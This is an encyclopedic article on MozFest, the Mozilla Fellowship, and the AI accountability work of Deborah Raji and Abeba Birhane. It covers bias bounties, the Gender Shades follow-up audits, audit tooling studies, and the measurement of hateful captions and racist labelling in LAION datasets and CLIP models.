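# Mozilla Fellows and AI accountability researchers at MozFest

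## What MozFest and the Mozilla Fellowship are

MozFest, short for the Mozilla Festival, is a yearly gathering on technology and society organised by the Mozilla Foundation, the US non-profit that owns the maker of the Firefox web browser. The Foundation also runs the Mozilla Fellowship, which pays technologists, researchers and activists to work for a fixed term on a problem such as online privacy or bias in artificial intelligence (AI).

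Deborah Raji and Abeba Birhane have both taken part in MozFest and the Mozilla Fellowship. Raji is a computer scientist who works on methods for checking AI systems, and Birhane is a cognitive scientist who examines the data used to train them. Both study AI accountability, which means that those who build or deploy an AI system must answer for its effects and face consequences for harm. The festival and the fellowship grew out of Mozilla's interest in the open web and took up AI later.

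### The festival

Mozilla held the first MozFest, then called the Drumbeat Festival, in Barcelona from 3 to 5 November 2010. Mozilla's *Drumbeat Festival* (2010), the event's wiki page, gives the theme as "Learning, Freedom and the Web". Mozilla's accounts of the event's size differ. About ten years later, the Mozilla Foundation described it as a convening of 200 leaders. The introduction to a book on the event, which Mozilla asked the writer Anya Kamenetz to put together, gives the number as 400 people, half from the web and half from the world of learning.

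The festival took place in London for most of the following decade. AI was on the programme by the tenth-anniversary edition. Mozilla Foundation's *MozFest 2019 Highlights* mentions a crowded training session on AI for young people and a sold-out BBC talk on machine learning. Both were part of MozFest House, a run of nearly 50 smaller events before the main weekend.

Mozilla planned to move the festival to Amsterdam next, but the pandemic pushed it online. The first online edition ran from 8 to 19 March 2021 (Mozilla Festival, 2021), and the 2022 and 2023 festivals were also online. Mozilla held smaller in-person events in Amsterdam under the name MozFest House. The June 2024 schedule included a walk around the data centres in the city's Science Park (Mozilla Festival, *MozFest House Amsterdam*, 2024), and Mozilla brought in the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, for sessions on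 reporting about AI (Mozilla Foundation, 2024).

The full festival returned to Barcelona on 7–9 November 2025, at the Poble Espanyol, with "unlearning" as its theme. It stayed in the city for 28–30 October 2026 but moved to Fabra i Coats, a former textile factory. Belshaw (2026), in *What I learned at MozFest 2026*, thought this a much better venue. The 2026 theme, "Wilding", refers to letting gardens and forests regenerate by themselves. Collings, York and colleagues (2026), in *EFF's Reflections from MozFest 2026*, describe a large gathering of panels, talks and hands-on workshops. Their employer, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, sent four people. The festival's website, Mozilla Festival (2026), advertises "2000+" people and "200+" sessions and installations, which are rounded promotional figures rather than a count.

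Meeting in person also keeps some people out. Mozilla sold a €45 community badge for the 2025 festival, but a cheap ticket does not help someone who cannot enter Spain. Alex Hanna, director of research at the DAIR Institute and a speaker that year, recalls in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *MozFest 2025* (2025) that the opening speaker talked about people whose visa applications had failed.

### How people get onto the programme

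MozFest's organisers invite some speakers and select others from open session proposals. Mozilla emphasises the open proposals, telling prospective visitors on the Mozilla Festival site, "Most festivals hand you a program. We build ours with community." Mozilla Foundation's *People-powered action* calls the practice "federated design".

Main-stage speakers are invited. Mozilla Festival (2025) promoted twelve speakers by name, including the scholar Ruha Benjamin and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. At earlier editions, Mozilla ran its curated talks and panels as a series called Dialogues and Debates. Beyond the main stage, the 2025 Mozilla Festival session list is much more mixed. It includes a lab on making generative AI models misbehave to find their weaknesses, a talk on how a project called Datávoros checks mobile apps for trackers, and a workshop in which people decorated cookies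 to think about software that teams build in a hurry.

In 2026 the organisers brought curation and open proposals closer together. Curators chose topics for each track, and would-be speakers aimed their proposals at those topics. Mozilla Foundation's *Developers Wilding* offered applicants four "conversations", one of them about the security of AI agents, and told them to pick the one where their work belonged. Accountability had a place in the advocacy track, which APC's *Mozilla Festival 2026* describes as exploring the limits of traditional advocacy in holding technology systems to account. (APC is the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of digital rights groups.)

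Participants also have some access to the main stage. In 2025 the moderator of a debate on regulation referred to Tang as "he/she/whatever". Audience members objected, including Sasha Costanza-Chock, who took the microphone and also asked what regulation could do about the use of AI systems in Gaza. Participants then pressed the organisers for a response and got a main-stage panel on transgender people and technology, which Hanna moderated.

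An invitation to speak on the main stage is a fair sign of what Mozilla wanted its audience to hear, but one workshop among some two hundred sessions is a much weaker sign, even when a fellow runs it. For example, Louis Barclay, who gave his title in the 2025 programme as Senior Fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, ran a workshop where people wrote parodies of the technology industry.

### The fellowship

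The Mozilla Foundation funds each Mozilla Fellow for a fixed term to carry out a project, which may be a tool, a dataset, a piece of research or a creative work. The Foundation's *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations* gives the current terms: up to ten fellows, with projects that a person can finish in 12 months.

Embedded fellows work with a civil society organisation on a problem the organisation has chosen. They receive a $75,000 stipend and a $25,000 project budget. Instituto Fogo Cruzado in Brazil, a 2026 host, wanted a fellow to automate its tracking of police violence and extend it from 4 state capitals to 27. Independent fellows define their own projects and receive $100,000 plus the same project budget. Mozilla expects them to have a track record already. Fellows own what they make but agree to release their code and non-confidential content under open licences.

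Mozilla also offers coaching, contact with earlier fellows and access to its "platforms", which it says include MozFest. This access is the formal link between the fellowship and the festival. It does not guarantee fellows a slot, and the terms do not require them to present there.

The Foundation says it has supported more than 200 fellows in over a decade. That total covers every subject the programme has funded, so it doesn't show how many fellows researched AI accountability. The 25 fellows Mozilla (2018) announced for 2018–2019 worked in openness, science and technology policy. One was a neuroscientist building open-source hardware, and another was studying how Nigeria enforces net neutrality.

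Mozilla turned to AI the following year. Mozilla Foundation's *Cultivating Public Interest Technologists* describes ten fellows from the 2019–2020 cohort whom Mozilla placed with civil society organisations. It chose hosts whose work fitted its new goal of "trustworthy artificial intelligence". In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation appointed six Senior Fellows in Trustworthy AI for up to two years to work on obstacles it identified as bias, lack of transparency and poor data governance. Birhane was one of the six. Another, Apryl Williams, studied how dating platforms sort their users by race, and Amber Sinha worked on a regulatory framework for AI transparency. Mozilla also gave the grade of Senior Fellow to a parallel group in tech policy. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Welcomes Five New Senior Fellows in Tech Policy*, these fellows have the same maximum term and are expected to make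 policy recommendations on trustworthy AI.

The programme has since expanded to more subjects, and its fellowships have become shorter. The call for 2026 lists "Auditing AI Systems" as one of six focus areas, alongside privacy, climate justice, creators' rights, data and open infrastructure. Nominations opened on 9 November 2025, the last day of that year's festival, and closed on 30 January 2026. Mozilla planned to announce the new fellows in June. Researchers who want to audit AI systems can still apply, but the programme no longer has a senior grade specifically for that work.

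### Fellows, former fellows, advisers and allies

Event pages and biographies lag behind researchers' job changes, so a label such as "Mozilla Fellow" needs a date. A current fellow holds a fellowship on that date, and a former fellow held one earlier. A Mozilla adviser does work for the Foundation under another arrangement. An allied researcher takes part in the festival's accountability programme without holding a fellowship at the time, so a former fellow who returns to speak is also an allied researcher.

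Birhane has been most of these. Mozilla Foundation's *Senior Fellows* dates her fellowship to 2022–2023. A profile by Shandukani Mulaudzi adds that it lasted 15 months and ended in May, which puts its start in early 2022. The profile describes her as a Mozilla consultant afterwards. Birhane (2024), in *AI For Good*, gave her post as Senior Advisor, AI Accountability, at the Foundation on the slides for a talk on 5 March 2024. That November she launched her own research group, as Trinity College Dublin's *The AI Accountability Lab* (2024) reports. She was still its director seven weeks before the 2025 festival, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican* (2025).

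Birhane came to MozFest in 2025 as a former fellow and the head of a university lab. That July, hours before her keynote at the United Nations' AI for Good summit in Geneva, the organisers had asked her to cut slides. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI for good, with caveats* (2025), they wanted no mention of Palestine or Israel, "war crimes" in place of "genocide", and no slide on Meta's illegal torrenting of data. MozFest then invited her to give the talk uncut, according to *Abeba Birhane*, an episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe. The festival was giving a platform to a researcher it already knew, not presenting the results of a fellowship it was paying for.

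Sources differ on when Raji's fellowship began. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Fellowship and Awards News October 2020* (2020) already calls her a fellow, while her curriculum vitae lists a Senior Technology Fellowship, worth $120,000 a year, from 2021 to 2025. The curriculum vitae separately lists a research fellowship in trustworthy AI from 2021 to 2023 and says that she led Open Source Audit Tooling, a Mozilla project on the tools that auditors use, from 2022 to 2025. By any of these dates, Raji was a current fellow at the online festival of March 2021, and the speaker list describes her as one. Because the curriculum vitae gives only years, it is unclear whether the fellowship had finished by the festival of November 2025.

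During the 2021 festival, Raji also held a fellowship at the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. This makes it harder to tell which fellowship to credit for work on the League's bug bounty project. The Mozilla Foundation counts that work as part of her Mozilla fellowship, but her own record lists the League as a separate employer with its own project on reporting harms.

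Raji's website lists her Mozilla fellowship as a past position and describes her as still finishing a doctorate at Berkeley. Stanford RegLab's *Deb Raji*, which appears to be more recent, describes her as a visiting fellow at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, who will become an assistant professor of computer science in autumn 2027.

### Audits and accountability

An algorithmic audit is a systematic check of an AI system against a stated standard or claim. If a company says that its face recognition works equally well for everyone, an auditor can test the claim by comparing the system's error rates on photographs of different groups of people. Testing a system without a standard or claim may be useful, but it is exploration rather than an audit because the system cannot pass or fail.

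In a first-party audit, the organisation that builds or uses a system checks it itself. In a second-party audit, it hires an outsider. A third-party auditor, such as an academic, journalist or campaigner, has no contract with the organisation.

In AI accountability work, people with more access to a system tend to have less independence. Employees can inspect code and training data and raise problems before launch, but their employer decides what the public hears. A hired auditor may see nearly as much but has a reason to keep the client happy. Outsiders can publish whatever they find but often have access only to what is public. Raji and eight co-authors set out a framework for internal audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), and she also wrote a 2023 chapter with Costanza-Chock and Joy Buolamwini on how to make third-party audits credible.

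Any audit can produce a finding, but accountability also requires a person or body able to impose a consequence. Birhane's work on photo cropping shows the difference. A Twitter user had noticed that the site's automatic cropping tool cut a Black man out of a picture and kept a white man in. Birhane and her collaborators, who did not need the companies' permission, examined the cropping tools of Twitter, Apple and Google. According to Mulaudzi, they found that the tools consistently favoured white people over Black people and tended to centre on women's bodies instead of their faces.

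That finding did not require any of the three companies to change its software. A regulator could have used it to open a case, a court could have weighed it in a discrimination claim, or a company's managers could have read it and withdrawn the tool. The researchers could do none of these things, so the effect of their audit depended on whether it reached people who could.

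## Deborah Raji on algorithmic audits and bias bounties

At the online festival in March 2021, Deborah Raji took part in two sessions on how outsiders can expose harm in AI systems. One was a conversation about paying people to find bias, and the other was a panel on the film *Coded Bias*.

Raji held the conversation with Camille François, another Mozilla Fellow, in the Dialogues and Debates series. They discussed whether bias bounties can become as mainstream as bug bounties (Mozilla Festival, *Hunting Biased Algorithms*, 2021). Companies pay bug bounties to people who report security flaws in their software. A bias bounty would reward reports of discriminatory or harmful behaviour by an AI system.

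Raji presented research from her other fellowship, at the Algorithmic Justice League. The League's CRASH project (Community Reporting of Algorithmic System Harms) looked at bounties alongside other ways for people to report harm and get redress. The League's *CRASH Project* lists François as a co-lead. One of its examples is a teacher who loses a job after a low rating from an automated assessment tool. The teacher may be unable to know that the algorithm was biased, let alone prove it.

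Raji appears in *Coded Bias*, a documentary about what followed when Joy Buolamwini, the League's founder, discovered racial bias in face recognition. At the festival, Raji led a panel with the criminologist Renée Cummings, the roboticist Ayanna Howard and Ifeoma Ozoma, who runs a consulting firm on technology accountability. According to Mozilla Festival's *Responding to Coded Bias* (2021), the panel's themes included discrimination by race and gender, representation and civic engagement. Spelman College organised the panel with Mozilla and two other academic groups as part of a lecture series on Black women and technology.

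### Re-testing face analysis after Gender Shades

The reading list for the bounty session included Gender Shades, an audit by Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, and the follow-up that Raji wrote with Buolamwini. Gender Shades tested commercial software that labels a face as male or female. The auditors used Microsoft, IBM and Face++ products as any paying developer would, without inside access. They tested the products on photographs of parliamentarians, of whom 44.6% were women and 46.4% had darker skin. In some other face datasets of the time, as few as 5.4% of the people had darker skin, so a product could score well on those datasets while mislabeling most of the darker-skinned women in them.

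In December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies a version of the paper that named none of them, then published it with the names in February 2018. Security researchers follow a similar process when they find a flaw, warning the company and giving it time to respond before telling the public.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 to see whether naming the companies had changed anything, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, IBM within 66 days and the others in a little over six months. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates narrowed from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++. IBM only halved its gap, from 34.4 to 16.7.

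Raji and Buolamwini added two companies that Gender Shades had not named. Amazon's software mislabelled 8.66% of all faces and 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and the figures for Kairos, a smaller company, were 6.60% and 22.50%. This is decent evidence that public naming works, but the comparison is loose. They measured Amazon and Kairos only once, so it is unclear how much either had improved since 2017. Kairos had also discussed Gender Shades in public, so it was already under some of the same pressure. The error rates leave out faces that the software failed to detect, so a product could miss many dark faces without raising its error rate.

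Amazon fought the findings. Raji told a reporter for ZDNet's *The new weapon in the fight against biased algorithms* that it was "a huge battle" and that the company was "incredibly hostile and defensive", though this is her side of the dispute. The study tested gender labelling, while the worry about Amazon was that it promoted face recognition to the police. Matching a face to a suspect is a different task, so the error rate for one does not give the error rate for the other. However, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2019 that similar concerns about bias apply to face recognition more broadly.

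### The case for bias bounties

The argument for bias bounties, borrowed from computer security, is that outsiders find flaws that companies miss, rewards and rules organise scattered finders into a community, and companies then fix the flaws they learn about. Experience in security offers some support for all three claims. Netscape started the first bug bounty in 1995, and in 2020 Google paid $6.7 million to 662 researchers. At the festival and in her interview with ZDNet, Raji was interested in the model but doubted it would transfer easily.

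Gender Shades is good evidence that outsiders can find problems. But Buolamwini and Gebru, who wrote it, were specialists, as were most of the people who had exposed biased systems by 2021. A bounty reaches people who already know how to test software, but it may not reach the teacher in the CRASH example, who has the best evidence of harm and the least idea how to demonstrate it. *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, which Raji and Buolamwini wrote with Kenway, François and a fifth author and the League published in January 2022, warns against building a community that shuts out people from other fields and overvalues technical skill.

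Bounty rules are harder to write for algorithmic harms than for software bugs. Nobody disputes that software has a flaw if a stranger can read a customer's messages, but the person affected by an algorithm and the company may disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. The people running a bounty have to settle that before they can set a reward. Raji wanted a formal process with a clear way to rank harms, because at the time someone would write an article or a tweet "and it'll go viral". Kenway and colleagues found that people who report flaws sometimes get nothing, and that a handful of platforms dominate the bounty business.

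Raji most doubted the last premise. A company can usually fix a security flaw with a patch, but it may have to redesign a biased model or withdraw the product. The people a biased model harms are often not customers. A man whom the police arrest because of a false face match did not buy the software and cannot stop buying it in protest, so the seller loses little by leaving it unchanged. Raji expected companies to cooperate only under regulation or "extreme public pressure".

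Bounties could reduce that pressure. Kenway and colleagues point out that the company running a bounty can typically keep the reports secret, and bounty platforms depend on such companies for their income. The companies in Gender Shades knew that their results would become public alongside their rivals' scores. A confidential report removes that incentive. The League's researchers therefore wanted a guarantee of some form of public disclosure, according to the summary in AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022).

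Their report draws on interviews, earlier research and the history of security bounties. The interviewees included the chief executive of the large bounty platform HackerOne and people who ran a bounty for the Pentagon. The report is a good guide to how a bounty could go wrong, but it does not measure whether bounties reduce harm.

In 2021, Twitter ran a bounty through HackerOne, inviting outsiders to test its image-cropping algorithm, one of the tools in which Birhane and her collaborators found bias. The bounty was a weak test of whether such programmes make a company fix its product, because Twitter had already dropped the algorithm that May, after public complaints and its own analysis. Kenway and colleagues had written that an organisation needs a "digestive system", meaning staff and procedures that can assess reports and act on them. A bounty can keep collecting reports after those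 staff have left, and Twitter dissolved its ethics and accountability team in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company.

Flaw reporting has continued in other forms. MozFest's 2023 schedule included a session on AVID, an open database of AI vulnerabilities, and the 2025 festival included a lab on making generative models misbehave. Databases help people learn from earlier failures, but most record harm only after it has happened and often rely on second-hand reports. Ways to discover harm are still scarce. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, the abstract of a 2025 workshop talk, lists harm discovery among the needs that audit tools neglect.

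### Tools for auditors

By then Raji had shifted from recruiting auditors to providing them with tools. She and Mozilla launched Open Source Audit Tooling (OAT) in February 2022. In her launch post, Raji defines audits as "evaluations with an expectation for accountability", so a measurement doesn't count as an audit if nobody has to answer for it. She complains that auditors work in isolation and either build their own tools or adapt general ones. Mozilla planned to map the existing tools, consider ways to fill the gaps (perhaps with a public competition) and then carry out the best idea. It counted almost anything useful as a tool, including test datasets, software and document templates.

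The mapping produced *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a study Raji wrote with Birhane and three others. The researchers held 27 interviews with 35 people who audit AI or build tools for auditing it, and compared what they needed with what was available. They looked for tools in academic papers, news reports, government documents and legal files, then searched Google and the code-sharing site GitHub until they stopped finding new kinds. The first version covered 390 tools and the latest covers 435.

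Most of the tools help with evaluation. In the 390-tool version, 184 help auditors set or manage standards and 116 measure a system's performance. Only 43 help people discover harms, 13 support campaigns for change and two help auditors communicate their results. The imbalance matters given Raji's definition of an audit, because an auditor can easily find software to calculate a fairness score but has to improvise to get someone to act on it.

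In interviews, a government auditor said 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant and whether they could be joined. The researchers found no audit tool for that job. A journalist built custom scrapers, programs that collect data from websites, but said they "break all the time". Reddit and Twitter had begun to charge heavily for data that auditors relied on. Other interviewees feared retaliation, with reason. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were using data from volunteers to study its political advertising.

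Some auditors distrusted help from companies even when they could get it. One civil society auditor said companies mostly give access to people willing to say nice things about the technology. The journalist said inside access could be "a trap" because it offers a limited view, and preferred to study a system's outputs, where its effects on people are visible.

Ojewale and colleagues started from their own professional contacts, held all the interviews in North America and Europe and searched in English, so the study may have missed a good deal elsewhere. A tool's presence in the collection also doesn't show that anyone uses it. The 184 standards tools include 75 statements of principle and similar documents, which take far less work to produce than a working scraper. The numbers for campaigning and communication may be low partly because people do this work with ordinary tools such as email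 and spreadsheets, which nobody advertises as audit software.

Despite those statements of principle, several interviewees said they lacked usable standards. An earlier survey of 152 practitioners found that only 7% followed a standardised framework for an entire audit. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a study on which Raji also worked, Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2023) warn that without agreed practices, a company's claim that its product has been audited is hard to verify and may do more harm than good.

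MozFest held a session called "Standards, labels, and classifications in the algorithmic auditing space" on 20 March 2023, and Mozilla Festival (2023) lists Birhane among the speakers. She was then in the last months of her fellowship and working with Raji on the OAT research, so the session links that work to the festival fairly directly. The two OAT studies came out through academic channels the following year.

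### Which audits have consequences

In the other study, the same five researchers asked what audits had achieved. For *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), they collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022. They also examined audits by journalists, civil society groups, governments, law firms, consultancies and companies. For each kind, they recorded who did the work, why and how, and what changed as a result.

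Academic audits often had no clear effect, and few came with a concrete demand. The word "accountability" appears in only 14% of abstracts for audits of products and models, and in 9% for audits of datasets. This measure is crude, since a paper can pursue accountability without using the word, but it is consistent with the other findings.

Birhane and colleagues credit journalists with the most impact. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup, two US news organisations, helped bring about a settlement that required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing adverts, and helped end the use of an algorithm that had favoured rich, urban patients for liver transplants. Civil society groups also had success in court. The American Civil Liberties Union won an order in Idaho that stopped cuts to welfare for people with developmental disabilities, which an algorithm had calculated.

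The study is less reliable as a ranking. It compares a broad sample of academic papers with a few organisations outside academia. The two news outlets are among the best known for this work, so an ordinary newspaper investigation may achieve no more than an ordinary paper. The researchers also counted effects generously, including press coverage. The academic sample stops in 2022, before chatbots came into wide use.

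In the individual cases, successful auditors tended to name a specific target, say what they wanted it to do and have an ally with the power to force it to act. The case of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, shows how an audit can go wrong. HireVue commissioned an audit from a consultancy, ORCAA, and set the audit's scope. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the result. The company announced changes, including an end to its use of facial analysis, only after a privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

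### Whether audits entrench industry power

Cases like HireVue's are one reason the AI Now Institute, a US research group that studies the power of technology companies, opposes making audits the centre of AI policy. It accepts that third-party audits have exposed harm and energised campaigns, but it objects to laws and voluntary schemes that rely on audits instead of firm prohibitions. These require a procedure, which a large company can treat as a routine business expense. If nobody has defined harm, the company or its paid auditor can choose to examine whatever threatens the business least.

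If the law gives researchers access to data but does nothing else, universities, charities and the people harmed have to find the problems, usually with little money. Companies can still decide who counts as a researcher, object that a request is too burdensome or insist on reviewing results before publication. An audit for bias also doesn't settle whether a system should be used at all. A city may not want its police to have a face recognition system even if it is equally accurate for everyone.

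The auditors concede much of this. Birhane and colleagues write that audits cannot deal with every harm, such as the concentration of corporate power, and treat them as one part of a wider strategy. Raji wants to strengthen weak outsiders. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues argue that AI policy has neglected a lesson from other fields about giving third parties an effective role. AI Now also wants legal protection for independent researchers, so the two sides are closer than they appear.

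The remaining disagreement is about political effort. AI Now thinks that attention to audits crowds out stronger measures. The work of journalists and litigators suggests that audits can also supply evidence for such measures, as in the liver transplant case. AI Now's objection is stronger against audits that companies commission, because these rarely lead to demands the client would dislike.

### Evaluators with inside access

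It is harder to say where this leaves evaluators who work inside AI companies by invitation. Anthropic (October 2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI (November 2026) announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

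OpenAI's four assessors work under agreements with the company, so however independently they think, they fail the no-contract test for third-party auditors. METR's position at Anthropic looks much the same. But the test also groups them with HireVue's consultant, which seems too harsh on people who can publish a report the company dislikes. They can probably see things that no outsider could, such as how a model behaves before release.

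The risks are those AI Now describes. The companies chose which outsiders to let in, OpenAI has a say in what its assessors study, and both companies can remove material before publication. How much this matters will depend on what they remove, and readers of a redacted report can't easily judge that.

Anthropic likens METR's staff to resident bank examiners. But bank examiners work for a regulator, which can order the bank to change its practices. METR has no such power over Anthropic.

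## Abeba Birhane on auditing training data

Birhane mostly examines training data, whereas Raji's audits of face analysis tested finished products. The main study of Birhane's Mozilla fellowship compared two collections of captioned web images and found more hateful text in the larger one. Her MozFest keynote in November 2025 seems to have relied on other audits.

### How a dataset audit works

Auditors usually start with a sample, because the datasets are too large to read. LAION-5B has nearly six billion captioned images, and Buschek and Thorp write in *Models All The Way Down* that viewing each for one second would take 781 years of full-time work. The auditors then choose a measure, such as the share of captions that a hate-speech detector flags, and also apply it to a second dataset, or to the same one before and after filtering, for comparison. If models trained on each dataset exist,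 the auditors can give them the same test to see whether their behaviour differs too.

Testing only a model's outputs may reveal that it labels Black men as criminals, but not whether it learned to do so from the captions in its training data. Researchers who audit the dataset can look for the source. They can also find material the model may never reproduce, such as a stranger's medical scan, and see what a filter removed before training.

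Auditors can do none of this when the data are secret. OpenAI did not release the 400 million image-text pairs behind CLIP, its model for matching pictures with descriptions, so outsiders could test the model but not inspect its data. LAION, a German non-profit, published its datasets. Auditors can therefore criticise LAION in detail, while companies that keep their data secret avoid the same scrutiny, even though their data may be no better. Checking even open data takes substantial resources. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, put the storage needed to download one LAION dataset at 6.2 terabytes, before any analysis.

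### Hateful text in two LAION datasets

LAION-400M contains about 400 million image-text pairs, and LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, contains 2.32 billion. Both come from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages. The captions are alt text, which website owners add to images so that screen readers can describe them to blind users. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was trained on LAION data.

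In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 captions from each file in the two datasets, for a total of 3.2 million from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. They ran the captions through Pysentimiento, a free language tool that estimates how likely a text is to be hateful, targeted at particular people or aggressive. A caption failed if any score was above 0.5.

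The failure rate rose 15%, from 0.298% of captions in LAION-400M to 0.344% in LAION-2B-en. The researchers report "nearly 12%" because they cautiously compared the top of the margin of error for the smaller dataset with the bottom of the margin for the larger. At these rates, the full datasets would contain about 1.2 million and 8 million failing captions, respectively. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, since the samples were huge and the files within each dataset gave similar results.

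The detector is a weaker point. In one of the researchers' own examples, a T-shirt listing with the slogan "shut up and be a don like nancy" scored 0.559 for targeted speech, so it would count as a failure. Another example is a plea for someone to tell a man to burn his trousers. If the larger dataset has more joke T-shirts, they could explain some of the rise. The detector also gave scores above 0.9 to captions describing sexual violence, so it does catch some vile material. Birhane and her colleagues asked others to repeat the count with different detectors.

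They also checked LAION's safety filter, which rated images without reading the captions. Among images the filter passed, 0.24% of captions still scored as hateful, compared with about 6% among images it flagged. Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering text and images together. They also want dataset makers to publish the raw scores so that users can set their own limits, since a model for illustrating children's stories needs a stricter limit than one for stock photographs.

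### Whether size was to blame

Two datasets are too few to establish that hate increases with size as a rule, as the title "hate scaling laws" suggests, and these two differ in more than size. LAION's developers used CLIP to score how well each caption matched its image, then dropped pairs that scored below 0.3 for LAION-400M and below 0.28 for LAION-2B-en. Birhane and colleagues say the lower cutoff may explain the increase in hate, and they also suspect that the larger dataset drew more heavily on low-quality parts of the web.

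Christo Buschek, a journalist and software developer who became a Mozilla Fellow in 2025, investigated LAION-5B with Jer Thorp. They found that 16% of all pairs scored within 0.01 of the minimum score, so raising it by 0.01 would have removed more than 937 million pairs.

A fairer comparison would recount the hateful captions using only the pairs in LAION-2B-en that score at least 0.3, which researchers can do because the files record each pair's score. If the rate dropped back to about 0.298%, the looser filter would be the likely cause of the increase. Size might still be partly responsible, because Birhane and her colleagues suspect that LAION lowered the threshold to reach five billion pairs. But the result would suggest that developers could build a large dataset without a higher rate of hateful captions if they kept the filter strict.

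Buschek and Thorp also show that the captions have little to do with describing pictures. About 140 million image-caption pairs come from Shopify, where sellers write alt text to rank well in search engines. LAION's language detection software was also poor. It classified 34 million captions as Luxembourgish, a language with about 300,000 speakers, though most were in English or another language.

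The investigation came out in March 2024, according to Open Future's *Seeing like an algorithm* (2024), so it predates Buschek's fellowship. Mozilla Foundation's *Christo Buschek* describes his fellowship project as a set of methods and tools that journalists can use to check AI companies' claims about their products.

### The face-labelling test

To see whether the data affected models, Birhane and her colleagues used OpenCLIP, a public collection that includes models of the same design trained on each LAION dataset. They showed the models photographs of 597 people from the Chicago Face Database, all with neutral expressions and the same grey T-shirt. The people had consented, been paid and reported their own race and gender. Each model scored how well eight labels fit each photograph: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person. All except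 "human being" came from OpenAI's own bias test of CLIP.

The 2023 study reported that, for one large model design, the share of faces for which "human being" scored highest fell from 18.6% to 9.4% when the training data grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs. The share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose from 14% to 77.4%, and the share of Black women from 21.2% to 41.3%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, rose from 73.9% to 75.4%, so a developer checking only that score would have thought the model had improved.

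However, in a follow-up, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues tested 14 models and found that the smaller designs applied the "criminal" label less often when trained on more data. The table gives the share of men each design labelled "criminal".

| Design | Black men, 400M pairs | Black men, 2B pairs | White men, 400M pairs | White men, 2B pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
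| ViT-B-32 (smaller) | 99.5% | 79.6% | 89.3% | 33.3% |
| ViT-B-16 (smaller) | 89.0% | 49.5% | 62.6% | 26.9% |
| ViT-L-14 (larger) | 12.4% | 77.4% | 8.1% | 61.3% |

More data made the label more common in one design and less common in two, so the study does not show that scale always makes models worse. But Black men received the label more often than white men in every case, and the gap in ViT-B-32 grew from 10 to 46 percentage points even though both rates fell.

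Mozilla Foundation (2024) left out this complication when it announced that models trained on larger datasets are more likely to classify people of colour as criminals, a claim that is wrong for the smaller designs. Birhane also went beyond the evidence when she told Mulaudzi in 2023 that "scale only degrades the datasets further".

The test is artificial because seven of the eight labels are insulting and the model has to choose one. The researchers admit that different labels or wording could easily reverse the results. The test is good evidence that the models had learned a racist association, but it does not measure how often a real product would call a person a criminal.

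Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, also found that the more data a CLIP model was trained on, the more closely its biased impressions of faces resembled people's. This fits Birhane's view that models learn society's prejudices, but it is a different claim from saying that larger datasets contain a higher share of hate.

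### Audits and disclosure rules since then

The LAION studies are now dated. The largest model in the face test had 428 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, which is very small by current standards. LAION has also changed its data, though after a different audit. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, and LAION withdrew the dataset. It later released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, which removed the links it had identified as leading to potentially illegal material but did not resolve concerns about hateful captions.

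The most useful later work on bias covers all of LAION-400M instead of a sample. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues used software to draw more than 276 million boxes around people in the images and label their perceived gender and race. They found that the data disproportionately linked men, and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, with crime. They could also predict 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion from how often things appeared together in the data. This connects data to model behaviour more directly than comparing two datasets does, but it is a correlation, the prediction covers gender and not race, and the software guessed both from appearance.

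*No Safe Dose* (May 2026) goes further towards testing cause and effect, using image generators that the researchers trained themselves to study the impact of contaminated data. Birhane's team had to use models that others had released. Researchers who train their own can change the data and keep everything else the same, which is needed to resolve the dispute about scale.

Other auditors have moved from offensive content to privacy and consent. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examines CommonPool, a web dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, for personal information in captions, images, links and image metadata. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) studies how website owners signal that they don't want their content used for training. *Privacy in Image Datasets* (2026) looks for pregnancy ultrasounds, which families may consider private but which a filter for hateful or sexual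 material would not be designed to remove.

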